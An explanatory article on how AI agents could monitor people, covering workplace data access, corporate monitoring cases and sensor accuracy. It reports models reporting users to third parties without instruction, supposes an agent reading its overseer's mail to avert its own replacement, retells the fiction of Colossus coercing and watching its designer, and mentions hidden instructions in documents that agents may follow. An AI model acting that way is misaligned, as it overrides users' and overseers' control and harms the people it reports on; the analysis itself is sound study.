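# Monitoring of People by AI Systems: How an AI Could Observe Those Who Work With or Against It, and What Limits It

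## What it means for an AI system to monitor people

An AI system monitors people when it repeatedly or continuously collects information about what they say, what they do or where they are. Its sources may be an organisation's email and shared files, or cameras, microphones and phones. In *Surveillance*, Lyon (2022) traces monitoring from the watchmen of ancient cities through factory foremen to the databases of present-day companies, with more and more technology between the watcher and the person watched. With AI, software can also work out what an ordinary message is about and act on it without anyone's approval, for instance by writing to a third person.

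Such software is usually called an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task through several steps by using tools such as email, file search or a web browser. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model takes in the available information, chooses a tool or a next action, observes the result and revises its plan. Saying that an agent "decides" to report somebody is shorthand for saying that the model, given everything it had read so far, produced a command to send a message when it could have produced some other command or none.

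In a hypothetical surveying firm of forty people, every work laptop has an AI agent that is allowed to read mail, calendars and shared files and to send messages. Each morning one of the surveyors, Ruth, asks it what she has to do that day, and it goes through her mail and gives her a list. The firm is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and sets its instructions. Those instructions are in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before anything Ruth types and that she cannot change. Tom, the IT manager, is an overseer, who can test the agent, correct it, restrict its access or shut it down. The agent can also read Tom's mail, including any message in which he tells a colleague that he plans to replace it next month.

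Ruth's mailbox also holds metadata, which is data about who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they wrote. Suppose she exchanged nine messages with a recruitment agency last week, all after seven in the evening. A system could guess that she was looking for a new job without opening any of them.

### Monitoring and surveillance

Surveillance is monitoring meant to influence, manage or control the people observed. Lyon defines it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" and includes protection among its purposes, so a system that watches a mailbox for fraud against its owner would count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* requires close and sustained attention to a particular person or group for a particular reason. It includes listening and even smelling, as with drug-sniffing dogs, and treats surveillance as ethically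 neutral in itself. *Monitoring and Surveillance*, another encyclopedia entry, limits the word to police and security officials looking for evidence of wrongdoing, which would leave out the surveying firm.

When the agent reads Ruth's mail to make her list, it monitors her and everyone who writes to her. This is not yet surveillance in the sense of influence or control. If the firm then tells the agent to note which employees are in touch with recruiters, the reading becomes surveillance, even though the agent opens the same messages as before. Someone who could see only which messages the agent opens would notice no difference.

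A known weakness of defining surveillance by a list of purposes is that the definition excludes conduct that looks like surveillance but has a purpose not on the list. AI systems make such a definition harder to apply, because it may be unclear whose purpose the monitoring serves, and because, as Lyon notes, surveillance can take place without any operator deliberately observing anyone.

### Whose purpose the monitoring serves

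An AI system can monitor people in three ways. In instructed monitoring, the operator has told the system to watch people. In unprompted reporting, the system reports on someone while doing another task, without being told to. In self-directed monitoring, the system gathers information about people for a goal of its own. The three differ in who is responsible, and the amount of evidence for each varies widely.

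Automated systems are commonly instructed to monitor people. Jeong and colleagues point to social media platforms that scan posts for signs of suicide or self-harm, sometimes involving emergency services, and to banks that search for suspicious activity and alert regulators. These are purpose-built systems, not general assistants with access to someone's whole working life. Jeong and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was not yet evidence of surveillance by agents in actual use. But the access that such surveillance would need is spreading. Estonia gives high-school students free use of an AI assistant, and Malta plans to give every citizen an account.

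The same researchers formally define what an instructed agent would do and call it agentic surveillance. They compare two runs of one agent on one request, with and without a surveillance instruction in the system prompt. The agent counts as surveillant if it meets two conditions when given the instruction. The probability that it sends material from the session to a recipient outside the user's task must be at least δ, a threshold above zero, and its answer to the user must differ from the ordinary answer by no more than a small amount ε. The second condition is the important one for Ruth, because she gets practically the same list of tasks either way and cannot tell from it whether the agent had the instruction.

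To show how little work this takes, Jeong and colleagues configured Claude Cowork, an agent that Anthropic sells for general office tasks. In their scenario, a PhD student receives the agent from an academic advisor, who controls its settings. When the student asks for a summary of what needs doing, a hidden directive makes the agent forward the summary to the advisor over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The directive includes the innocuous phrase "career growth opportunities", and the agent reports a start-up's job offer from the student's files under that heading. The researchers needed only a few revisions of the instructions to produce this behavior. They wrote this single scenario themselves and ran it on their own Slack, so it shows that such monitoring is easy to set up, but not how often anyone does it.

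The operator is mainly responsible for instructed monitoring, having written the instruction and chosen the recipient. The developer, the company that trained the model, shares some responsibility if the model readily follows such instructions. In the PhD scenario, the advisor could hardly argue that the agent went beyond the directive's mild wording, since that wording was a disguise. Responsibility is harder to assign when the operator is careless. If the surveying firm asks its agent to "flag anything relevant to staff retention" and receives a report on Ruth's medical appointments, the report results from both the firm's aim and the model's interpretation of it.

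In unprompted reporting, the agent reports someone without being told to. Suppose Ruth asks for her list, and the agent finds a message in which a colleague agrees to backdate a survey. The agent then writes to the firm's compliance officer or to a regulator. The evidence comes from tests by Jeong and colleagues, in which six of ten leading models reported users without explicit instruction. Their formal definition of agentic surveillance does not cover such cases because it requires a surveillance instruction. A looser definition would cover any use of an agent's access to a person's data to report on that person to someone else, whether or not anyone instructed the agent to do so.

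Nobody chose the outcome here, and the developer and the operator share responsibility for it. The developer's training produced the tendency. The operator supplied the mailbox and the ability to send messages, and could have withheld permission to write to outsiders. Whether "blame" is the right word depends on the case. Jeong and colleagues observe that an agent that alerts head office to a dangerous workplace may prevent a disaster, and that the same capability lets a state or an organisation monitor behaviour that harms no one.

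In self-directed monitoring, the agent might search Tom's mail for his plans to replace it, because knowing the date would help it stay in use. Such monitoring is mostly hypothetical among deployed systems. It would go against the wishes of both the operator and the employees. The people who built and deployed a system capable of it would be responsible, above all the developer, and so would the operator to the extent that it gave the agent access it did not need.

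These arrangements are difficult to tell apart in practice. A log entry showing that the agent opened Tom's message at 9.14 is compatible with all of them. Jeong and colleagues add that even complete logs are of limited help to users, because no one has time to check every file an agent opened and every message it sent, and few have the expertise.

### From collection to action

Any monitoring that has consequences goes through four steps: collection, interpretation, decision and action. Lyon gives a similar list of data collection, analysis, interpretation and action. It helps to include analysis in interpretation and make decision a separate step, because two systems may draw the same conclusion about a person and then respond quite differently.

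In the surveying firm, the agent collects information by opening Ruth's messages and interprets it by inferring that she is looking for another job. It then decides whether to ignore this, mention it to Ruth, or tell her manager, and it acts when it sends a message. Each step can go wrong in a different way. The agent may lack access to the one message in which Ruth turned the recruiter down, or it may have that message and misread it. It may understand the situation but treat a private matter as reportable, or choose the right response and send it to a different person named Ruth.

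A military example shows how widely the steps of monitoring can be separated. *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, describes Operation Igloo White, which the US Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at a cost of around $1 billion a year. The operation targeted supply trucks rather than particular people, but it followed the same sequence. Thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, shaped like twigs, plants and animal droppings, detected engine noise, body heat, movement and the smell of urine. Computers at a centre in Thailand used the signals to show a moving shape on a map and calculate its course. Jets received the coordinates, and the computers could also release the bombs. The cycle normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

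The Air Force claimed to have destroyed over 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee observed that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine, and then used the trail while the bombs fell on empty jungle. Collection worked, since the sensors picked up real sounds, and action was fast. The inference from the sound of a truck to the presence of a truck failed, and the speed of the other steps left no point at which a person might have caught the mistake.

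The surveying firm's agent has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can make sense of a long and evasive email, which no computer of 1968 could do, but it sees only the accounts it can open, so it would miss a conversation in the car park. A finding about one step therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. For example, a model that has been shown to read mail accurately may still not respond sensibly to what it reads.

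Decision is especially important with agents, because so much of it may be left to the model. Jeong and colleagues distinguish reports sent on a schedule, reports sent after the agent has confirmed a specific activity, and anticipatory reports, in which the agent infers what a person may be about to do. A weekly report requires little judgement about when to write, but an anticipatory report depends on a prediction, so a weakness in the agent's interpretation directly affects the person concerned. They also separate internal recipients, such as a manager, from external ones, such as a regulator or a newspaper. A mistaken report is harder to retract once it has left the organisation.

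### The machine that watches its designer

*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, imagines a machine that monitors the people responsible for it. The United States of North America gives Colossus, a computer under the Rocky Mountains, control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and the governments give in. Colossus then uses cameras and microphones to monitor Charles Forbin, who led its design, at all hours. According to SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* (2015), Cleo Markham, a programmer on Forbin's team, serves as his go-between during this surveillance.

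Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) shows the equipment an AI uses to monitor people. According to *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an analysis of the film's technology, the computer begins with over 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices that take in radio, television and satellite traffic from around the world. These cannot pick up what Forbin says to his colleagues in person. Jovial Jay recounts in *Colossus* that the computer therefore demands audio and video surveillance of the facility and threatens further launches to get it. Technicians install cameras with microphones throughout the grounds and in the missile silos, and the computer can turn and zoom them. They also install a terminal in Forbin's quarters.

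Forbin, now a prisoner, claims that Markham is his mistress and that he needs time alone with her. He and the computer negotiate four nights a week, which Forbin and Markham use to plan an attack on the machine. The attack fails. In TCM's synopsis of *The Forbin Project*, Colossus learns of an attempt to overload it, orders the execution of two technicians and blows up missile sites in both countries. Of the four steps, Forbin had found a gap in collection, but any plot required action outside the bedroom, where the machine could observe almost everything.

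This is self-directed monitoring, although Colossus has no private ambition at the start. Its builders gave it the goal of preventing war, and it watches Forbin because he might interfere. The analysis of the film's technology connects this with instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to improve its own equipment and secure resources, because both help it achieve that goal. An assigned goal can thus lead a system to develop an "end of its own." *Colossus*, an essay on the film, remarks that the scientists who built the computer, Forbin especially, come away almost free of blame.

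The plot rests on some strong assumptions. People install new sensors when the machine orders them to, because it can kill them if they refuse. Nobody can switch it off, because its makers gave it irrevocable control of the weapons. SFFWorld's reviewer found these makers too trusting to be quite believable.

Most real monitoring needs none of this. The surveying firm installed its agent willingly and paid for it. Mailboxes, calendars and phones were collecting information before any AI system read it. *Surveillance and Computation*, an essay on computers in film, distinguishes the camera-and-microphone watching in such stories from the mining of large bodies of data, and describes the staring machine as a vivid metaphor for data mining. People can give an agent broad freedom for convenience, without any threat of missiles. Jeong and colleagues report that users often switch their agents to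 a mode that allows every action without confirmation. Employers can also add some pressure. In the setting these researchers consider, employees cannot disable the agent, and those who avoid using it may look as if they have something to hide.

The film's machine is also more open than it had to be. Red lights on its cameras show where it is looking, and Forbin knows that it is watching him and can negotiate over the hours when it does. Ruth has no similar signal to show when her mailbox is being read. The film's threats and irrevocable control require a machine that acts against its own operator. Instructed monitoring requires only an operator who wants it, and unprompted reporting requires only an operator who has granted broad access and a model that tends to use that access to report people.

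## What an AI system can read on an organisation's network

An operator can give an agent broad access with a few settings in an administrator's console. Before one of Ruth's messages can turn up in a report, someone connects the agent to a service, the agent takes on a set of permissions, it searches, the text it finds goes into the model's working context, and the surrounding software stores some of that text. Different people can see or stop each step, and Ruth has very little control over most of them.

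### How a message reaches the model

A connector is a link that gives an AI system permission to read or act in another service, such as a mailbox. Sometimes the user sets it up. Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) reports that Cat Wu, who runs product for Anthropic's coding agent, gave an assistant access to her own Gmail so that it could flag important senders. She knew what she was granting and could withdraw it, unlike the people who write to her. In a company, an administrator can make the connection for everyone. Tom is the administrator at the surveying firm, and Ruth may first learn of the connection when the agent appears on her laptop. Some assistants need no separate connector because the mail provider builds them in. Engadget's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* explains that Google switched on many of its free Gemini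 features in Gmail by default, and that users who don't want them have to clear a box under "Smart features".

In a common design, a connected agent can open only what the person asking could already open. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes this design in the company's own products, where the software checks the user's permissions again at every query. If Tom removes Ruth from a folder, the assistant should no longer be able to open it when she asks her next question. The description is Slack's own marketing and includes no independent test.

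Inherited permissions restrict an assistant less than they seem to. Many organisations have folders that someone once shared with the whole staff by mistake. Suppose the surveying firm's salary review is in one of them. Ruth has been able to open it for three years without knowing it existed, but an assistant that searches everything she has access to could find it the first time she asks about pay. Slack calls this problem over-permissioning, and says older systems often relied on people not knowing where to look. Only the person who controls the folder's sharing can fix it, and that person may have left the firm.

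Anthropic chose another arrangement for Claude Tag, an agent that joins Slack channels as a member. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), administrators decide which tools and information it may use in each channel, and an agent set up for the sales team does not share its memories or data with one set up for engineers. Access then depends more on the channel than on the person asking. A firm could also give an agent its own account with access to every mailbox. No employee's permissions would then limit what the agent reads, and it could use Tom's mail to answer Ruth's request for a task list.

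The agent then searches by sending a query and getting back the matching passages, so it rarely needs to go through a whole archive. During a call with a customer, Wade Foster, who runs the automation company Zapier, asked an agent for a slide presentation based on two months of Slack messages about that customer. The agent built it during the call, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

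Some search products query the messaging service each time, while others first copy all the messages into their own index outside the service. In May 2025 Slack changed its terms to forbid outside applications from keeping such copies. Tech Trenches reports that Glean, a company whose search tool had indexed Slack messages, was then limited to one query at a time. Administrators may be able to monitor the searches closely, because Slack promises them logs of what each outside assistant opened and what it did on a user's behalf, whereas Ruth normally sees only the answer and perhaps a few links.

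The passages go into the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The permission attached to the original message then no longer has any effect. Whether the agent repeats a confidential email to somebody depends on the model's training, its instructions and the tools it can use. Tech Trenches points out that a document can also contain a line written for the model that human readers can't see. An agent may follow that line as an instruction, possibly days later if the agent has a memory. Ruth can stop a task she started, provided she notices something wrong, but she can't stop one that a colleague started, even if it is reading her messages.

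Products differ in what they keep afterwards. Slack says that the models behind its own AI retain nothing between requests, but it also offers administrators a record of who asked what, so the firm may have Ruth's full question even if the model doesn't retain it. Claude Tag builds a memory from the channels it is in, and administrators can view a log of everything it has done and who requested each task. Tech Trenches reports that the content is held for thirty days by default, and that large customers can ask for none to be kept.

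Illingworth (2026) notes in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft's compliance software audits every exchange with Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The software also copies the prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. If an employee asks Copilot how much notice she must give before leaving, her question goes into that folder. According to Illingworth, nobody has yet shown that an employer read such a prompt and disciplined the person who typed it.

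### What the records contain

The records on an office network differ a good deal in what they show about a person's plans, relationships and movements.

| Record | Plans | Relationships | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Offers, negotiations, complaints | Who writes to whom, how often, and who receives copies | Travel bookings and receipts |
| Chat | Ideas and disagreements at an early stage | Who answers whom, how quickly and in what tone | Online status, and messages such as "running late" |
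| Documents | Budgets, forecasts, earlier versions of a decision | Authors, commenters and everyone with access | Little beyond the times of edits |
| Code history | Features in progress and features the team dropped | Who reviews whose work | Working hours, from the time stamps |
| Calendars | Meetings that have not happened yet | Who meets whom, and who has no invitation | Where a person expects to be, hour by hour |
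| Meeting transcripts | The reasons people gave for a decision | Who agrees, objects or stays silent | Who attended |
| Access logs | Files that someone opened before a decision or a resignation | People who open the same files | Door entries, log-in times and network locations |
| Screen captures | Unsent drafts and whatever else was open | Conversations in apps that have no connector | Maps and bookings on screen, and idle periods |

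Unlike most of these records, a calendar is mostly about the future. An agent can read in it where Ruth will be on Thursday instead of inferring this from her past. If the firm's doors have electronic locks, access logs are the only records here that can place her at a particular door at a particular minute, though they contain no opinions or conversation.

Meeting transcripts have changed the most. What people said in a meeting used to be kept only in someone's notes, if at all. At Zapier, recorders now save many video meetings, and the notes often go into Slack, where an agent can search them. Joe Inzerillo, an executive at Salesforce, told the Journal that he has an agent search shared meeting transcripts when he can't remember where he heard something.

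### Agents in the chat channels

Claude Tag went on sale in a test version on 23 June 2026. Anyone in a channel can give it a task by typing its name, and everyone there can see what it is working on. If an administrator turns on its "ambient" behaviour, it also posts without being asked, flagging information from its channels and connected tools and following up on threads that have gone quiet. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes how it uses its memory and any standing instructions to decide when to join in. An agent that does this has to follow conversations in which nobody has asked it for anything.

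Fortune (2026) contrasts Claude Tag, a visible member of public channels, with Salesforce's Slackbot, a private assistant for one user at a time. Claude Tag's visibility gives staff some warning but does not show them everything it can learn from, since an administrator can also give it access to other channels and data sources. Anthropic says Claude Tag does not report from private channels. Employees who can see the agent still cannot keep a message from it. Tech Trenches notes that an administrator invites the agent in, and the person who wrote the message has no switch to block it.

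Some executives now want such agents to have more text to read. In August 2026 the Journal described companies whose leaders urge staff to write in public Slack channels instead of sending private messages. Foster argues that agents work better the more context they have. Slack gives Zapier the percentage of each person's messages that go to public channels, and Foster turned this into a friendly contest among his executives. He had recently reached 79%, and his marketing chief 98%. Max Keenan, who founded a company that sells software for emergency dispatchers, said he had "recently gone to war" against private messages at work.

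This has a practical use. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, has grown from 10 people to about 800, and nobody can read every channel. An agent collects updates from the 100 most relevant public channels and turns them into a podcast for the commute. Mathijs De Vaan, a professor at Berkeley's business school, accepts that private messages contain important information, but he warns that people may brainstorm less freely in public. All of these examples come from technology companies, several of which sell AI products, and Inzerillo thought the practice more common at AI laboratories and young firms. They are therefore little evidence of how an ordinary surveying firm behaves. By November, though, The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) described staff as under increasing pressure to communicate in ways that AI can harvest.

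Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has given the clearest example of what a manager can do with all this text. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* reports that he said on a podcast that he can ask Slackbot any question about his company, including what his five biggest deals are and what his employees are upset about. Foster's slides about a customer involved reading employees' messages but had nothing to do with managing the employees. Benioff's question about upset staff was about the employees themselves, so it counts as surveillance as well as monitoring, though it may have been benign and the answer may have named no one.

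If Slackbot inherits its user's permissions, as Slack says it does, it answered Benioff from public channels and conversations he could already open. Its answer would not have drawn on complaints that two engineers exchanged in private messages. If a company persuades those engineers to talk in a public channel, the chief executive can read their complaint without any change in permissions. Other employers use separate software to analyse employee messages. Entrepreneur, citing CNBC, lists Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks among the companies that have done so with tools from a firm called Aware.

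Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 organisations that use Claude and reported that automation imposed from above can raise fears of workplace surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*. The interviews left out organisations that had tried Claude and stopped using it.

### OpenAI's search for leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses an AI system with this kind of access to look for employees who talk to journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises the claim, which The Information, a technology news site, based on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to that person, when an article about the company's internal operations appears, the security team feeds the text into a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system finds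 files or channels that contain the published information and uses the list of people who had access to them to suggest possible sources of the leak.

It is not known whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder reports that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal agent that analyses data in response to plain-language requests and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. Such an agent could serve the purpose, according to The Decoder, but nobody has confirmed that it does.

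If the account is right, the search works backwards from a published fact to the people who could have known it. A language model should be better at this than a keyword search, because a reporter's paraphrase may share no distinctive word with the memo behind it. But the model would produce a list of people with access to the file, which doesn't show who leaked it. Someone on the list may never have opened the file, and the real source may have heard the news in conversation and not be on the list. Even a short list will consist mostly of innocent people, since a leak often has a single source.

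How much the list narrows the search depends on how many people could see the information. A memo shared with six people leaves six possible sources, but a post in a company-wide channel leaves every employee. A separate article in The Information put OpenAI's size at 3,000 people and reported, from former employees, that everyone there used Slack constantly. So a company that moves its discussions into public channels to help its agents also makes its leaks harder to trace by this method.

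Inherited permissions stop Ruth's colleagues from searching her mailbox through an assistant, but not a security team whose own permissions cover every mailbox. The law in some countries may restrict such a search, but the software will still run it. In the reported version, at least, the system only suggests names, and the security team decides what to do about them.

### Recording staff to train agents

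AI companies also use what their employees do at work to train agents to do the same work. Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters, from internal memos, that in April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. The software, called Model Capability Initiative, ran on a list of work-related apps and websites. Meta said its models were good at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help by doing their daily work.

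Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance, according to Geo News' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*. By that account, the programme was monitoring but not surveillance, because its purpose was not to manage the people it recorded. Many employees still objected. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried the software might pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that the data might help build systems that could replace them. At first, employees could not opt out.

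In June Meta loosened the programme, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, as Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports. By then more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme, and the number later passed 1,800. The petition's organisers said the pauses did not go far enough.

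Meta then suspended the programme because one of its engineers discovered that data from it was accessible across the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that, according to an internal notice, 45,000 database tables were exposed. The data included full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* attributes the suspension to this leak and not to the protests. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained how it used the data or said whether it trained any model on it.

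Stone's assurance was about what Meta would do with the recordings, and Meta may well have kept to it. But the assurance could not protect anyone from a mistake in the settings that determined who could open the tables. The episode also shows how much a recording of mouse movements can pick up. A company that records screens to learn how people use a dropdown menu can easily end up with private conversations it doesn't need, if they appear on the same screen.

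Other developers want records that already exist. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that brokers offer companies six-figure sums for their emails, Slack messages and internal documents, sometimes with 48 hours to decide, then remove sensitive information and license the material to AI developers. Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026, left behind about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google offered $10 million for internal data from the airline, and a judge delayed the sale after the former flight attendants' union objected. Google says it is not seeking personal information and that an independent third party would exclude it or remove identifying details. SpaceX told its staff in August that it would train its AI model, Grok, on their data, according to the newsletter article *Don't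 Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*.

### Where the reading stops

An agent cannot read what none of its accounts can open. The surveying firm's agent cannot read Ruth's private mailbox, the phone in her bag or the notebook on her desk unless someone connects them. Access depends on where copies are stored, whoever wrote them, so if Ruth writes from her private address to a colleague's work address, the agent can read the colleague's copy. The same happens between companies. Tech Trenches gives the example of a firm that sends a confidential contract to a partner. The confidentiality agreement binds the partner, but the partner's administrator can let an agent read the contract without asking the sender.

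End-to-end encryption sets a firmer limit. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the message has only scrambled text, which an assistant on its servers cannot search. Workplace chat services with built-in AI search, by contrast, must be able to read messages to search them. Encryption stops protecting a message once a device displays it, so software that takes snapshots of the screen, as Meta's did, could record a decrypted message in any app on its list.

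An AI agent cannot search speech that nobody recorded, such as a conversation in a car park, and if it finds no mention of the conversation in anyone's email, it might conclude that none took place. Less speech goes unrecorded as meetings move to video and recording tools join them.

Deletion is the least dependable of these limits, because a message deleted from a mailbox may survive in an index, a memory or a log. In August 2026 Claire Vo, a founder of AI products, disconnected her Google account from Instinct, a personal assistant that Spear Street Technology was testing with a small group. Three hours later Instinct summarised her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* explains that the connector was off and Instinct was searching copies it had made earlier, the last of which reportedly dated from before the disconnection. This corrects an AI-generated summary in the OECD's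 *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, which states that the assistant continued accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. Nobody has confirmed that Instinct went on reading Vo's Gmail.

The correction changes who could have solved the problem. Vo had already used the control that Google gave her, and it seems to have worked, but Spear Street held the copies, so only Spear Street could delete them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records that Instinct also sent a harmless email from the account of another tester, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, without checking with her first. She disconnected it too, and the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. An assistant does not need permission to send mail if it only summarises it.

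Tom could run into Vo's problem at the surveying firm. If he switched off the agent's connector to the mail server, it would receive no new messages. But it could still answer questions about everything Ruth had written up to that morning, unless he also had its index and memory erased.

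## What phones, cameras, microphones and radio signals reveal

An agent that reads mail works with words already typed. For it to learn where Ruth is in the building, who is standing next to her and what she says, a device must take measurements and software must turn them into a place, a name or a sentence.

Phones and cameras are designed to record things like location and images, and an AI system can receive this data if somebody gives it permission. A side channel is a signal that leaks information by accident, such as the sound of typing or the way a body distorts a Wi-Fi signal. One device can supply both kinds of information. If Ruth agrees to have a video call recorded, the recording will contain her words, as she expects, but also the clicks of her keyboard.

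### Phones and door badges

A phone works out its position from satellites, phone masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks. Under an open sky, the result is usually right to within a few metres. Indoors, where walls weaken the satellite signals, the error can easily exceed the width of a room, and the phone may not be able to tell which floor it is on. Even rough positions, collected for a few weeks, show where the phone is kept at night and which address it is taken to every second Tuesday. But they are positions of the phone, and its owner may have left it in a desk drawer and gone somewhere else.

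A badge system has the same weakness, since it records the card and not the person carrying it. It also misses anyone who follows a colleague in without scanning a card. Many doors need no card on the way out, so the log may show when Ruth arrived but not when she left.

Badge and phone data normally come with a name, because the firm issued the badge and the phone is linked to someone's account. The other sensors in this section record a face, a voice or a pattern of interference, so naming the person requires another source of data.

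### Cameras

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with stored sets from people it has been set up to recognise. Gait recognition does the same with the way a person walks, which helps when the person's face is turned away or too far from the camera. A system can use the results to infer who entered a room, who was with them and how long they stayed.

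Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues (2026) write in *ARGUS*, a paper on Wi-Fi identification, that recognition by camera is highly accurate but needs a clear line of sight, and that spoofing, ambient conditions, obstructions, viewing angle and camera position can disrupt it. An office has most of these problems. A camera near the ceiling mostly captures the tops of people's heads, the window behind Ruth puts her face in shadow, and a row of desks hides everybody's legs.

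### Speech across a room

The usual measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words people said. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

*FFASR* (2026) compares how well speech recognition systems handle speech recorded close to a microphone and at a distance, in simulated rooms. Close up, the mean error rate was 4.4%, with every system between 3.8% and 5.4%. At a distance, the mean rose to 10.1% with little noise, 20.5% with more noise and 41.3% in the noisiest condition. In that last condition, the gap between the best and worst systems grew to about 30 percentage points. Anyone who judges these systems by dictating into a phone will overestimate how well they work with a microphone across a meeting room.

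Dictation systems can do worse in a real room where other people are talking. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) describes a test in which researchers played audiobook sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a distant microphone. With several other voices in the background, the systems' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because they left words out. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips.

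*FFASR* also found the opposite fault, in which some models produced repeated phrases or made up whole sentences when the audio contained only noise or very faint speech. This is arguably worse for the person being monitored than a gap in the transcript, because an invented sentence may credit Ruth with something nobody said, and an agent that has only the transcript can't tell it from her real words.

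A transcript is of limited use for monitoring unless it shows who was speaking. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested eight systems on 129 short office meetings, using one distant microphone's recording of each. Twelve people appeared in the meetings, three to seven at a time, and about 30% of the speech overlapped. The systems had to write down the words, separate the speakers and then recognise the same people in later meetings by their voiceprints, which are numerical summaries of a voice.

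Counting only errors in the words themselves, error rates ranged from about 30% to 39%. When the researchers also counted words credited to the wrong person anywhere in the series, the range was 32% to 61%. Adding typical office noise and background voices to the recordings raised it to between 50% and 79%. The lowest rates came from an academic system whose training data included material from the same collection of meetings, which may have improved its results. The best commercial system was made by the researchers' own company, so the ranking should be treated with care. There is less reason to doubt the general level of error, since their own product got more than a third of the words wrong or credited them to the wrong speaker.

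The systems also overcounted speakers, creating between 14 and 75 identities from 12 real people, and between 21 and 124 in the noisy version. If the software splits Ruth into three identities, an agent that looks up what she has said about leaving will find only part of it. If it merges her with a colleague, the agent will find his remarks under her label. Overlapping speech seems to be a large part of the problem. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, including overlapping speech in the voiceprints raised the error rate from 41% to 68%.

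These meetings were more orderly than most. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) explains that each lasted about six minutes and that a professional actor kept the conversation on a topic. When Vispute and colleagues ran the same systems on recordings of real dinner parties in people's homes, the combined error rate was between 55% and 90%.

A transcript with a third of its words wrong can still be enough for surveillance. "Recruiter" and "March" may well be transcribed correctly, and an agent could infer from them that an employee plans to leave in the spring. That inference could be wrong, because the transcript may have missed a word such as "not".

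Wearable recorders and smart glasses pick up the wearer's voice from a few centimetres away, so the error rate for that voice should be close to the low figures in *FFASR*, while people across the table remain distant speakers. The transcript should therefore be most accurate for the wearer, who chose to record, and least accurate for colleagues who may not have chosen it. Glasses with a camera also take pictures at eye level, a better angle for recognising faces than a view from the ceiling, at least when the wearer's head is still. Wearable devices also record in places where the building has no sensors. The firm's agent can access even a conversation in the car park if one of the speakers is wearing such a device and its recordings are saved to an account that the agent can open.

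### The sound of typing

Each key on a keyboard makes a slightly different sound. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, trained software to identify a laptop's keys by sound. The software identified 95% of keystrokes in recordings from a nearby phone and 93% in recordings made through Zoom.

Those figures don't cover keyboards that the software has never encountered. To test these, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, collected recordings from 53 people typing on 37 laptops. Four standard models identified 88% to 95% of keystrokes on familiar keyboards but only 48% to 58% on unfamiliar ones, because they had learned the sound of the particular laptop along with the sounds of the keys. The researchers then built a model that filters out much of each laptop's particular sound. It scored 98.9% on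 familiar keyboards and 81.3% on unfamiliar ones.

Language models can use context to repair many of the remaining mistakes. GPT-4's corrections raised the share of correct characters from 81.3% to 93.2%, and the share of perfectly recovered sentences from 42.6% to 72.8%. The 42.6% is oddly high, because if about a fifth of the characters are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, almost no sentence of 40 characters should come out perfect. Either the mistakes were bunched together or many of the sentences were very short. Correction added at most two or three percentage points for random passwords, which have no linguistic pattern to use.

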